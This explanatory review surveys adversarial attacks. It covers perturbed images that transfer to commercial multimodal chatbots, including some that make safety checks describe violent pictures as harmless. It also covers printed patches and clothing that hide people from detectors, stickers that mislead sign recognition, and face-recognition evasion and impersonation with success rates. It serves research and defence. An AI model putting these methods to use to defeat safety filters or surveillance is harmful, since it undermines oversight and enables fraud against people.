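Each *E<sub>j</sub>* is one of *k* public encoders. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The attacker solves this optimization problem with projected gradient descent. The formula does not involve the chatbot under attack. The attack works if the chatbot's own encoder also places the altered picture near the target, because the chatbot's language model then receives roughly the same input as it would for a picture of a person asleep with cats. CLIP puts text and images in the same space, so the target can also be a phrase.

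In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues deliberately used the simplest version of this attack. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent against several CLIP encoders, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They note that attacks on several models at once date from 2016. This simple attack was enough to produce false verdicts from several commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

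### O-Attack on commercial chatbots

O-Attack is one of the strongest published attacks of this type. It compares the outputs of several late layers in each encoder, while most earlier attacks compare only the last layer's output. It uses 15 layers in the largest of its three CLIP encoders and four in each of the smaller two. It also uses captions, pulling the picture towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the original. At every step it randomly switches off some of the surrogates' units, slightly more as the attack proceeds, so that the perturbation can't depend on any particular unit. It maximises the average match across surrogates and crops, minus a penalty for disagreement among them. On the six chatbots, the success rate fell from 81.4% to 71.2% without the random switching, and to 64.2% without the captions.

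Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each aimed at a different target picture of an everyday scene. They used a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps. They asked each chatbot to caption both the altered photograph and its target. A language model rated how similar the two captions were in meaning, from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares O-Attack with two earlier methods that used the same three surrogates. One of them, FOA-Attack, is the predecessor of Jia and colleagues' method.

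| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 77.1% |

O-Attack's lowest rate among the ten models was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. The gap to the best rival is smaller than it appears in the table, because M-Attack-V2, a later method with a fourth surrogate, averaged 65.5%. Flash-Lite is a light version of Gemini, and Nie and colleagues warn against applying one version's result to the rest of its family.

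The limit of 0.5 is fairly lenient, because the judge is instructed to give a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 to captions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Many of the published answers mix the two pictures. When the attack aimed a picture of a toy fire engine at geese on water, several chatbots described geese beside a brightly coloured dock. A picture of a motorboat aimed at sheep in a field was described as sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used an even lower limit of 0.3, but also counted how many of three keywords for the target appeared in the answer. Against GPT-5, VISTA had a success rate of 97%, with at least one keyword in 91% of answers and all three in 22%. These attacks reliably change the subject of the answer but seldom reproduce the whole target scene.

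The attack affects answers to questions as well as captions. Nie and colleagues asked six chatbots questions about the original pictures, and their average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% after the attack. The budget matters as much as it does for a white-box attack. On the same six models, the success rate rose from 47.7% at 8/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

More reasoning did not reliably protect models. Nie and colleagues attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five reasoning settings, from none to very high effort, and the attack success rate did not fall consistently. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a small drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 64% to 60% with extended thinking. A model reasons from its image encoder's output, so even careful reasoning can start from a misread image.

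### Newer models

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that it consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks. In November, Shahgir and colleagues tested still newer models with PRAF-Attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues had published this method in May, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. It starts from a coarse version of the target picture and sharpens it in two stages. They argue that matching fine detail from the beginning traps the search in features peculiar to the surrogates.

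Shahgir and colleagues started PRAF-Attack from a perturbation made by SPARK instead of from random noise. With five surrogate models and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of pairs against GPT-6.1 Sol, 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon. Without SPARK, the rates were 3 to 5 points lower. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, the rates were 17.3%, 49.6% and 36.1%. The team turned off the models' reasoning where possible and otherwise set it to low.

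These rates are lower than O-Attack's, but they do not show that newer models resist better, since Shahgir and colleagues did not try O-Attack. Even the same attack on the same model can give very different results. Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9%. For FOA-Attack, the figures were 50.2% and 20%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got the lower figures despite using a more lenient scoring limit, so the scoring cannot explain the gap. They also used 100 pairs of pictures instead of 1,000, and eight surrogates instead of three, but neither difference obviously accounts for a gap this large. A single success rate is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is.

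SPARK also needs only about one 150th of the computing that PRAF-Attack does. It was trained on 50,400 pairs of pictures and then produces a perturbation for a new pair without computing a gradient. Used alone, it succeeded on 53.4% of pairs across six open models, against 61.6% for PRAF-Attack with the same three surrogates. Someone who wants to alter thousands of pictures may still prefer SPARK. On kinds of objects missing from its training, however, SPARK alone succeeded on only 40.8% of pairs.

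### Why different models make the same mistake

Transfer was part of the subject from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a perturbation made to fool one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so their weights point in similar directions. In the cat-and-dog example, this means a high value of *p*.

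Nie and colleagues looked for such similarity inside chatbots. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two surrogate CLIP encoders and two open chatbots, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared how each layer arranged the photographs relative to one another. The arrangements in the surrogates and chatbots were similar, often more so a few layers before the end than at the last layer, which is why O-Attack uses several late layers. The team acknowledges that a similar arrangement does not guarantee that a perturbation will transfer. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on commercial models, whose layers are hidden.

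Some of the similarity exists simply because many chatbots use CLIP or a close relative as their image encoder. O-Attack succeeded on 95.5% of pairs against one of them, LLaVA-1.6. Success rates on such models may be a poor guide to success against a chatbot with its own encoder. In the November tests, the average success rate was 76.2% on the six open models and 53.2% on the three commercial ones. Training on the same public pictures may also make models similar, but companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributes.

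Models also differ in ways that limit transfer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show that ten image encoders concentrate on clearly different parts of the same photograph. Their attack usually directs the perturbation to the parts that matter to a chatbot. Without this step, its success rate fell from 97% to 91% on GPT-5, but from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Where transfer fails

Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Zhang and colleagues made 90 pictures by altering photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for each of the other nine, then asked four chatbots who was shown. The chatbots failed to give the right name for 84% to 96% of the pictures, but they gave the name the attackers wanted for only 22% to 54%. Hiding the right name only requires pushing the embedding away from the right person. Producing a chosen name also requires the surrogate and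 the chatbot to place the other person's pictures similarly in their embedding spaces.

Prominent text in a picture makes the attack harder, probably because chatbots read text well. For photographs of medicine boxes, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the limit on pixel changes from 8/255 to 32/255, and the chatbots still often mentioned the original text. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph fooled none of the models they tested, while altering the whole screenshot, including the text, fooled some. Even then, the attack failed when the user asked what the article said about the person, because the chatbot then relied on the headline.

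Image-based jailbreaks are pictures computed to make a chatbot break its own safety rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, they transfer unreliably between models, while misrecognition transfers better because it acts on basic visual features that different models share. A jailbreak also has to change how the language model behaves, and each company trains that behaviour in its own way. An attacker who only wants a forbidden picture to pass a filter may not need a jailbreak. Nie and colleagues asked chatbots to check pictures for violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking material. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures caught from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The chatbots were still following their rules, but they described the violent pictures as harmless scenes, such as a decorated kitchen.

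## Patches, stickers and clothing that fool cameras

The attacks described so far require the attacker to edit an image file. Someone walking past a surveillance camera can't edit its images and can only change what is in front of the lens. That change must still fool the model despite the effects of printing, distance, lighting and blur.

### Why a printed perturbation fades

A perturbation computed for an image file usually stops working once the image is printed and photographed. One reason is that an attack like the one on the cat-and-dog program works only if each change lines up with the weight it was computed for. If a slight camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, each change lines up with a neighbouring weight instead. Where neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half the changes then push the score the wrong way, and the total effect is close to zero.

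Distance also weakens the pattern, because each camera pixel averages more of the printed dots as the camera moves away. Suppose every dot is 8 steps too light or too dark, at random, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The typical change in the recorded value is 4 steps when a pixel covers four dots and 2 steps when it covers sixteen. Poor focus and movement blend neighbouring dots in the same way.

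Printers also get colours wrong, often by more than the perturbation changes them. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) allowed for errors of up to 15% of the full range in each colour channel when they prepared objects for 3D printing. That is about 38 of 255 steps, almost five times a perturbation limit of 8/255.

In 2016 Kurakin's group printed pictures altered with the fast gradient sign method, photographed them with a phone, and found that many still misled a classifier. But the team photographed the prints nearly head-on and used printed markers to straighten and crop each photograph automatically. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view, but two other groups soon demonstrated attacks that worked in real settings.

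### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues were one of those groups. They searched for a picture that misleads the model on average over many simulated photographs, and called the method expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(l \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

*T* is a range of possible transformations. Each *t* drawn from it turns the attacker's picture *x'* into one possible photograph, for example rotated by 10 degrees, dimmed and slightly noisy. *P(l | t(x'))* is the probability that the model assigns to the chosen wrong label *l* for that photograph, and 𝔼 is the average over all transformations. The condition on the right limits the visible change *d*, which is measured between simulated photographs because a large change to the original may look small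 to the camera.

The software cannot try every view, so at each step it draws a random batch of views and follows the average of their gradients. Averaging tends to cancel changes that help from only one angle and reinforce those that help from most angles. For the same reason, an attack on several surrogate models keeps the changes that work across them. For a solid object, the software must also work out how the colours on its surface affect each pixel. Once the object's position is fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the software can trace the gradient from the simulated photograph back to the surface.

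The team first tested the method in simulation, against the Inception v3 classifier. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target label, and the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the simulated views. For 200 combinations of a 3D model and a target label, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for a few.

The researchers then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso". They walked around each one and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the intended one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.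 The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

Athalye and colleagues found that an object needs a larger change to fool the classifier across a wider range of views, and some of their altered objects look odd. The method does not guarantee that an object will fool the classifier from views outside the simulated range. The team also had full access to the classifier.

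### Patches and stickers

An attacker who does not mind being noticed has an easier task. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) completely replaced one area of the image, with no limit on how much that area could change. They averaged over views, as Athalye and colleagues had, and over background pictures and positions, so that the patch would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

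Their explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. A photograph of a real toaster, inserted into pictures in the same way, worked far less well. A detector labels each part of a scene separately, so Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to add a toaster to the detector's list without removing the banana. They also tried the printed patch on a phone app whose model they had not used to compute it. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

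An attacker can even leave the scene alone. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a sticker with a pattern of dots for the camera itself.

Road signs became the standard test of physical attacks because a car approaches them from a changing distance and angle, and an error could be dangerous. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed black and white stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They confined the stickers to parts of the sign, in shapes that resemble graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer reproduces badly. They averaged over both real photographs of signs and simulated variations because they suspected that simulation alone misses some physical effects.

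The stickers produced the speed-limit label in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Against a second classifier, they worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. The team had built both classifiers, had full access to them, and gave them pictures already cropped to the sign.

### How an attack on a detector works

A car or surveillance system must first use a detector to find the sign or person. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that ordinary detectors still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt's group, which had shared its data with these critics, replied that it had studied only classifiers, and soon extended its method to YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors.

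A detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects, often many around the same person. After dropping the low-scoring ones, the software merges duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression: it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap between two boxes *A* and *B*, intersection over union, is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

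$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The most common attack lowers the confidence of every box around the person below the cut-off. A second approach moves or distorts the boxes so that none fits the person. A third disturbs the merging step, by making the highest-scoring boxes delete one another or by scattering them. The third approach cannot hide anyone without the other two, because merging always keeps the best box in a group.

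In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine all three in a patch called TriPatch. They argue that a detector can compensate if an attack hits only one stage. For instance, the box may still be in the right place when its score has dropped. Removing any one of the three parts from their calculation weakened the patch.

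Most studies count a person as missed if no box overlaps their true position by at least half, so a pattern can succeed by just shifting the box. A guard would still see the shifted box and look there. In *VFACamou*, a study of camouflage against drones, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested AdvTexture, a clothing pattern from 2022, on Faster R-CNN, an older and slower type of detector. AdvTexture's success rate was 62.2% when a box had to overlap the person by half to count as finding them, 37.2% when the required overlap was 0.3, and 8.1% when almost any overlap counted. Their own pattern stayed at about 93% throughout, so it removed the boxes rather than just shifting them.

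### From a printed patch to whole garments

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made the first well-known patch against person detection, described in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). The printed pattern hid people from a YOLO detector when they held it in front of their bodies. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can be placed anywhere in a picture and make a detector miss every object in it.

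*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) retested the 2019 patch on YOLOv5, a later detector, with simulated people in varied scenes. The patch hid 12.6% of them, about the same as a random camouflage pattern, which hid 12.8%. Repeating the patch over the whole outfit raised its success to 62.1%. The same treatment raised AdvTexture from 39.1% to 96.9%, close to the 97.5% of the team's own clothing. The area a pattern covers therefore seems to matter at least as much as its design. AdvTiles adds a more natural appearance, since it builds the pattern from small tiles that fit together like ordinary camouflage.

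TriPatch's developers also retested the 2019 patch and got a very different result. It cut YOLOv5's mean average precision, a score that combines how many people a detector finds with how few false boxes it reports, from 100% to 13.4%. The two teams used different pictures and measures, and the TriPatch team probably recomputed the patch for each detector. A success rate for "the 2019 patch" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the pictures, the measure and how the patch was computed.

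Four projects from 2026 tested printed items on real people. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) targets systems that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Its shirt and trousers use printed fabric to mislead the ordinary camera and areas of aluminium film to change how warm the body looks to the thermal camera. AdvTiles and VFACamou are also full outfits, while TriPatch is a single square worn on the body. A dash in the table means that the paper's main text gives no figure.

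| Item | Wearers | Camera positions on real footage | Detectors, simulated / real | Success in simulation | Success on real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-and-thermal clothing | 5 | all round, 2–15 m | 5 / 5 | 99.6% | 71.0% |
| AdvTiles clothing | – | all round, several distances | 10 / – | 86.2% | above 90% at most angles |
| TriPatch | – | −30°, 0° and 30°, at 0.5–1.5 m | 8 / – | not measured as a success rate | shown in a chart only |
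| VFACamou clothing | 1 | from a drone, varying | 8 / 5 | 40–96%, depending on the detector | shown in a chart only |

Zhu and colleagues ran the most informative of these trials, taking 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal pictures from 116 videos filmed indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes in about 14% of the pictures, so part of the 71% would have happened without any attack. Clothes with a random pattern evaded the detectors no better than ordinary ones, so the remaining effect comes from how the pattern was calculated, not from its boldness. The fall from 99.6% to 71.0% gives a rough idea of how much fabric, folds, light and real cameras reduce the success of an attacker who knows the detector completely.

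The garments also work less well at a distance. In simulation, AdvTiles hid 95.9% of people at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. The share hidden by random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same distances, because the detector misses small figures more often. The attack's advantage over random camouflage therefore fell from about 79 percentage points to 29. VFACamou was trained on people of several sizes to reduce this problem. Without that part of the training, its success in simulation fell from 93.0% to 59.0%.

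TriPatch's physical test covers a much narrower range. The greatest distance, which the team calls far range, was 1.5 metres, and a camera on a wall or pole is usually farther away. The team ran 20 trials at each combination of angle and distance. In simulation, the patch reduced mean average precision to between 0.4% and 28.4% on the detectors it was computed for.

A pattern that hides its wearer from a detector can still attract attention. When Wang and colleagues repeated AdvReal, an earlier patch, over a whole outfit, YOLOv5 missed 97.2% of the people. But only 8.4% of the boxes it reported contained a person, so an operator would have seen scattered false alarms around the wearer.

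### Tests on cars

Commercial products are harder to test than research models because their makers keep the software secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers had no access to the system's internal workings, but their altered signs consistently misled it in real driving.

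*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked very reliably against certain systems, but success on one system did not carry over to others. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the researchers had expected from earlier papers.

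The researchers think that a design common in commercial systems, which they call spatial memorisation, may explain much of the gap. Once the car recognises a sign, it remembers the sign until it has passed that position, so an attacker must keep a stop sign hidden during the whole approach. If a pattern hides the sign in 90% of frames, and the camera records 20 independent frames, the chance that the car misses the sign in all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, though most papers would report the attack as 90% successful.

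The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since one brief error may be enough.

The researchers used attacks that academic groups had already developed on research models. An attacker who managed to copy a car's own model could probably do better.

### Clothing sold as camera-proof

Several fashion labels now sell garments that are supposed to defeat surveillance cameras. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* describes two brands, Urban Privacy and the Italian Cap_able. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, notes that people can refuse cookies on a website but cannot opt out of cameras in the street. The article gives no test results for the garments. It quotes a warning from the technology site Digital Trends that fooling one detection model in a controlled test does not show that a garment defeats face recognition in public.

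Detecting people and detecting faces are different tasks. Patterned fabric can make a person detector report an animal instead of a person, but software that looks for faces directly can still find one above the collar. A buyer of such clothing would need to know which kind of software a camera runs.

The wearer does not know which person detector a camera uses, so a pattern needs to work on models it was not computed against. The 2026 garments vary in how well they do this. Zhu and colleagues computed patterns against three detectors that combine visible and thermal images, and in simulation each pattern hid at most 1% of people from YOLOv11, which processes the two kinds of image separately. A pattern computed against several types of detector at once hid between 76.4% and 99.0% of people from four models not used to compute it. The version of VFACamou computed on Faster R-CNN hid 95.6%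 of people from the closely related Mask R-CNN but only 40.3% from YOLOv3.

Updating a detector can make a pattern less effective, just as changing supplier can. A version of VFACamou computed on YOLOv8 hid 66.9% of people from that detector in simulation, but only 13.6% from the later YOLOv9. The AdvTiles pattern for YOLOv8 transferred better, hiding 63.2% from YOLO26, which was released in 2026. A camera's owner can install new software or retrain the detector on pictures of such clothes, but the pattern on a printed garment can't be changed. The owner can also lower the confidence cut-off. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as missed unless a box scored at least 0.6, and a lower cut-off would detect some of the missed people but cause more false alarms.

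Surveillance systems also often track people across frames, and a tracker can keep following someone through short gaps in detection. At the 71% success rate of the visible-and-thermal clothing, the chance of staying undetected in ten independent pictures would be about 3%. Consecutive pictures are not independent, because the wearer's pose, distance and light stay roughly the same, so the real chance is higher. It depends on how long the wearer stays at unfavourable angles, which an average over separate pictures does not measure.

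## How face recognition is made to miss or mistake a person

Clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector leaves the face uncovered, and face recognition uses only the face. Face recognition matches people by comparing embeddings, so making it miss or mistake a person requires changing one of those embeddings.

### Moving a face across the match threshold

Many systems score two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

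$$\cos\theta = \frac{F(a)\cdot F(b)}{\lVert F(a)\rVert\,\lVert F(b)\rVert}$$

*F* is the network, and *a* and *b* are the two pictures. An evader looks for a perturbation *r* that minimises this score with their own stored photograph, and an impersonator looks for one that maximises it with the victim's:

$$\text{evasion: } \min_r \cos\big(F(x+r),\,F(x_{\text{own}})\big) \qquad \text{impersonation: } \max_r \cos\big(F(x+r),\,F(x_{\text{victim}})\big)$$

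Both keep *r* within a set limit. Many papers on faces call evasion "dodging", including *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose the threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.40, or an angle of about 66 degrees. A stranger whose photograph scores 0.15 against the victim's is about 81 degrees away and has to turn the embedding by about 15 degrees to impersonate the victim. A genuine user whose new photograph scores 0.70 against the stored one is about 46 degrees away and has to turn the embedding by about 21 degrees to avoid a match.

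In this example, the evader has further to go but can choose any direction that widens the angle. The impersonator has to move towards one point in a space that usually has between 128 and 1,024 dimensions (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*). Two random directions in such a space are nearly always almost perpendicular. With 512 dimensions, their cosine typically differs from zero by about 0.04, so random noise almost never moves a face far towards a chosen victim.

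### Errors without an attacker

Face searches can return false matches even without an attacker. The expected number is the number of strangers searched times the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million faces returns about 12 false candidates on average, and the chance that it returns none is only about 1 in 160,000. To average one false candidate in every ten searches of that size, an operator needs a false match rate of one in 120 million.

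Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. If the threshold in the example rises from 0.40 to 0.50 (an angle of 60 degrees), an impersonator has to turn the embedding by 21 degrees instead of 15, while an evader needs only 14 degrees instead of 21. The system would also now reject a genuine user who occasionally scores 0.45. A strict threshold therefore suits a bank, which mainly fears impersonators, better than a police watchlist, whose targets want to avoid recognition.

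When a search returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, an evader has to score lower than the 50 most similar strangers to drop off the list. Evasion gets easier as the database grows, because those strangers score higher.

The arithmetic assumes the same false match rate for everybody. In December 2019 NIST published tests of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. Most of the algorithms were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. People in some groups would therefore be more likely to be among the 12 false candidates, which a single average rate does not show.

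An attacker can also raise the odds of a false match without studying a particular victim by using a master face, a picture designed to match as many people as possible. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) compares master faces with the faces of random strangers, allowing 5 to 30 attempts, as many real services do. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the master faces succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often. Thirty random strangers would have a combined chance of about 0.3%, and eight times that is still only about 2.4% per account. A limit on attempts therefore protects a single account fairly well, but an attacker with no particular target could try thousands of accounts.

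### Evasion and impersonation in a public contest

NIST's tests are a good guide to ordinary errors but not to attacks. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* that the tests include false faces held up to a camera but do not explicitly cover adversarial perturbations. The group organised a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics to fill this gap. It computed perturbations on ArcFace, a public face network, and tested them on networks the contestants had built, so the attacks had to work on networks other than the one used to create them. The hidden test set had 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts.

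The table shows the attack success rate on three entries that differ in their defence. The last row gives the equal error rate on unaltered pictures, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common.

| Attack | Aim | Blur the picture first | Restore the picture first | Train on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation in small areas | Evasion | 41% | 28% | 41% |
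| Perturbation in small areas | Impersonation | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Perturbation computed at several scales | Evasion | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Perturbation computed at several scales | Impersonation | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Grid of black lines over the face | Evasion | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Corrupted pixel values | Evasion | 82% | over 99% | 95% |
| None (equal error rate) | – | 4% | 13% | 39% |

In the first two entries, evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation by the same method, which fits the geometry. The third entry showed the opposite, but it made so many mistakes on unaltered pictures that its figures under attack mean little. The two most successful attacks visibly damage the picture instead of applying a calculated perturbation, and a person would see at once that something was wrong.

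Simple blurring won this part of the contest. In the other part, entrants submitted programs to detect altered pictures, and the winner missed only 0.2% of them but also flagged 3.5% of the unaltered ones. All the entries came from research teams, so the figures are a better guide to the relative difficulty of the attacks than to the error rates of commercial products.

### When the attacker does not know how the face is cropped

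Companies seldom say which software finds, crops and resizes the face before the image reaches their network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much this software affects attacks. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities so that the photographs would no longer match a normal picture of the same celebrity. Every attack targeted ArcFace with full knowledge of it, and only the face detector used for cropping changed.

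Almost every altered photograph evaded recognition when the system used the face detector the attack expected. With a different detector, the attack's success rate fell to as little as 22%. The clearest example is LowKey, a tool meant to protect people's own photographs. With the expected crop, its altered photographs had an average cosine similarity of −0.58 to the originals. With another detector's crop, the average was 0.56, which would be a match at the threshold of 0.40. Switching to a detector that crops faces in nearly the same way made little difference, and changing the resizing method made almost none.

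The perturbation can weaken its own effect by slightly shifting the box that the face detector draws, which changes the crop. The boxes before and after the attack overlapped by about 94%, but the small shift still weakened LowKey, raising its score from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker knew both the detector and the network. Averaging over several crops while computing the perturbation recovered part of the lost effect, just as averaging over views helps a printed adversarial object. It raised LowKey's success rate against one unfamiliar detector from 66% to 90%.

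These rates don't directly measure the risk to a real system. The team set the threshold so low that 5% of strangers would match, 50,000 times the rate of one in a million. A strict system would require a much smaller change to the embedding, so evasion would probably succeed more often against it. However, a real attacker would rarely know the network.

### Glasses, forehead patches and a phone screen

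In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed a calculated pattern on eyeglass frames that let wearers evade a face recognition network or pass for somebody else. The frames became the standard example of a physical attack on face recognition. Glasses suit this attack because they are ordinary objects and sit close to the eyes. Wang and colleagues found 40 papers on such physical attacks published between 2016 and 2024, which used hats, stickers, masks, projected light and infrared lamps. Wang and colleagues note that most of this work tests older face networks, so it is weaker evidence about current products.

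*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch designed to work for any wearer. Without using gradients, a program added soft blobs to the patch at random and kept those that lowered ArcFace's similarity scores most. On digital photographs, the patch made ArcFace miss 80.7% of matches. FaceNet, which the team had not used to design the patch, missed 86.4%.

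A plain grey rectangle in the same place caused far fewer misses, 2.3% for ArcFace and 15.9% for FaceNet. But a patch showing another person's forehead raised FaceNet's miss rate to 68.2%. Most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore come from covering part of the face with somebody else's skin, and only the ArcFace result clearly depends on the calculated pattern. The team also filmed ten people wearing the printed patch as they walked towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The published video results include no plain patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the face.

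A phone can show a pattern without the printing errors that weaken a paper one. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patches on a phone that five volunteers held near their mouths in front of a commercial face recognition camera. The team knew nothing about the camera's software and computed the patches using three public networks. In 125 attempts with each type of patch, the two new types evaded recognition 56% and 48% of the time, against 24% to 28% for older patches on the same phone. The camera still recognised people correctly when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern.

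An attacker who evades a door camera mostly stays locked out. The attack is useful where being recognised would harm the attacker, as with a watchlist, but there a guard might notice somebody holding a lit phone to their face. The attack was tested with five volunteers and one camera, so it is also unclear how other products would react.

### A stranger's face that matches yours

In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Kim and colleagues generated a new face that looks nothing like a particular person but still matches that person in face recognition. The usual attack slightly changes an existing photograph so that it matches someone else.

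Their idea starts from the way face networks arrange people. Faces that share an attribute, such as being male, tend to lie in a region of the embedding space with fewer dimensions than the whole. Any embedding has a closest point in that region. If the region has *k* dimensions and the whole space has *d*, the cosine between a randomly chosen embedding and its closest point is on average about:

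$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

If men's faces span 100 of the 512 dimensions in a face recognition system's embeddings, the closest possible man's embedding to a typical woman's should have a cosine similarity of about 0.44 with hers. This is above the system's threshold of 0.40, so it should accept the two faces as the same person. The attacker generates the man's face with another network that turns embeddings back into pictures.

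The team tested this on a commercial face comparison service whose network is secret. The service returns a confidence score with each comparison, and an attacker can estimate roughly where the target lies from the scores of one batch of 100 comparisons. At the service's default setting, a confidence of 0.8, the attack succeeded on 67% to 94% of faces in the main tests. At 0.99, the setting the provider recommends for police work, it succeeded on 0% to 14%. On another collection of photographs, 9% to 41% of attacks succeeded at the stricter setting. These settings are on the provider's own scale and can't be read as cosines.

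The researchers then made false profile pictures from their own selfies, some with a different apparent gender, and uploaded them to dating apps. They passed the apps' live video checks as themselves and received verification badges. The live check could not detect this because a real person was in front of the camera and only the profile picture was false. A romance fraudster could use the same method to get a verified profile with a face that belongs to nobody.

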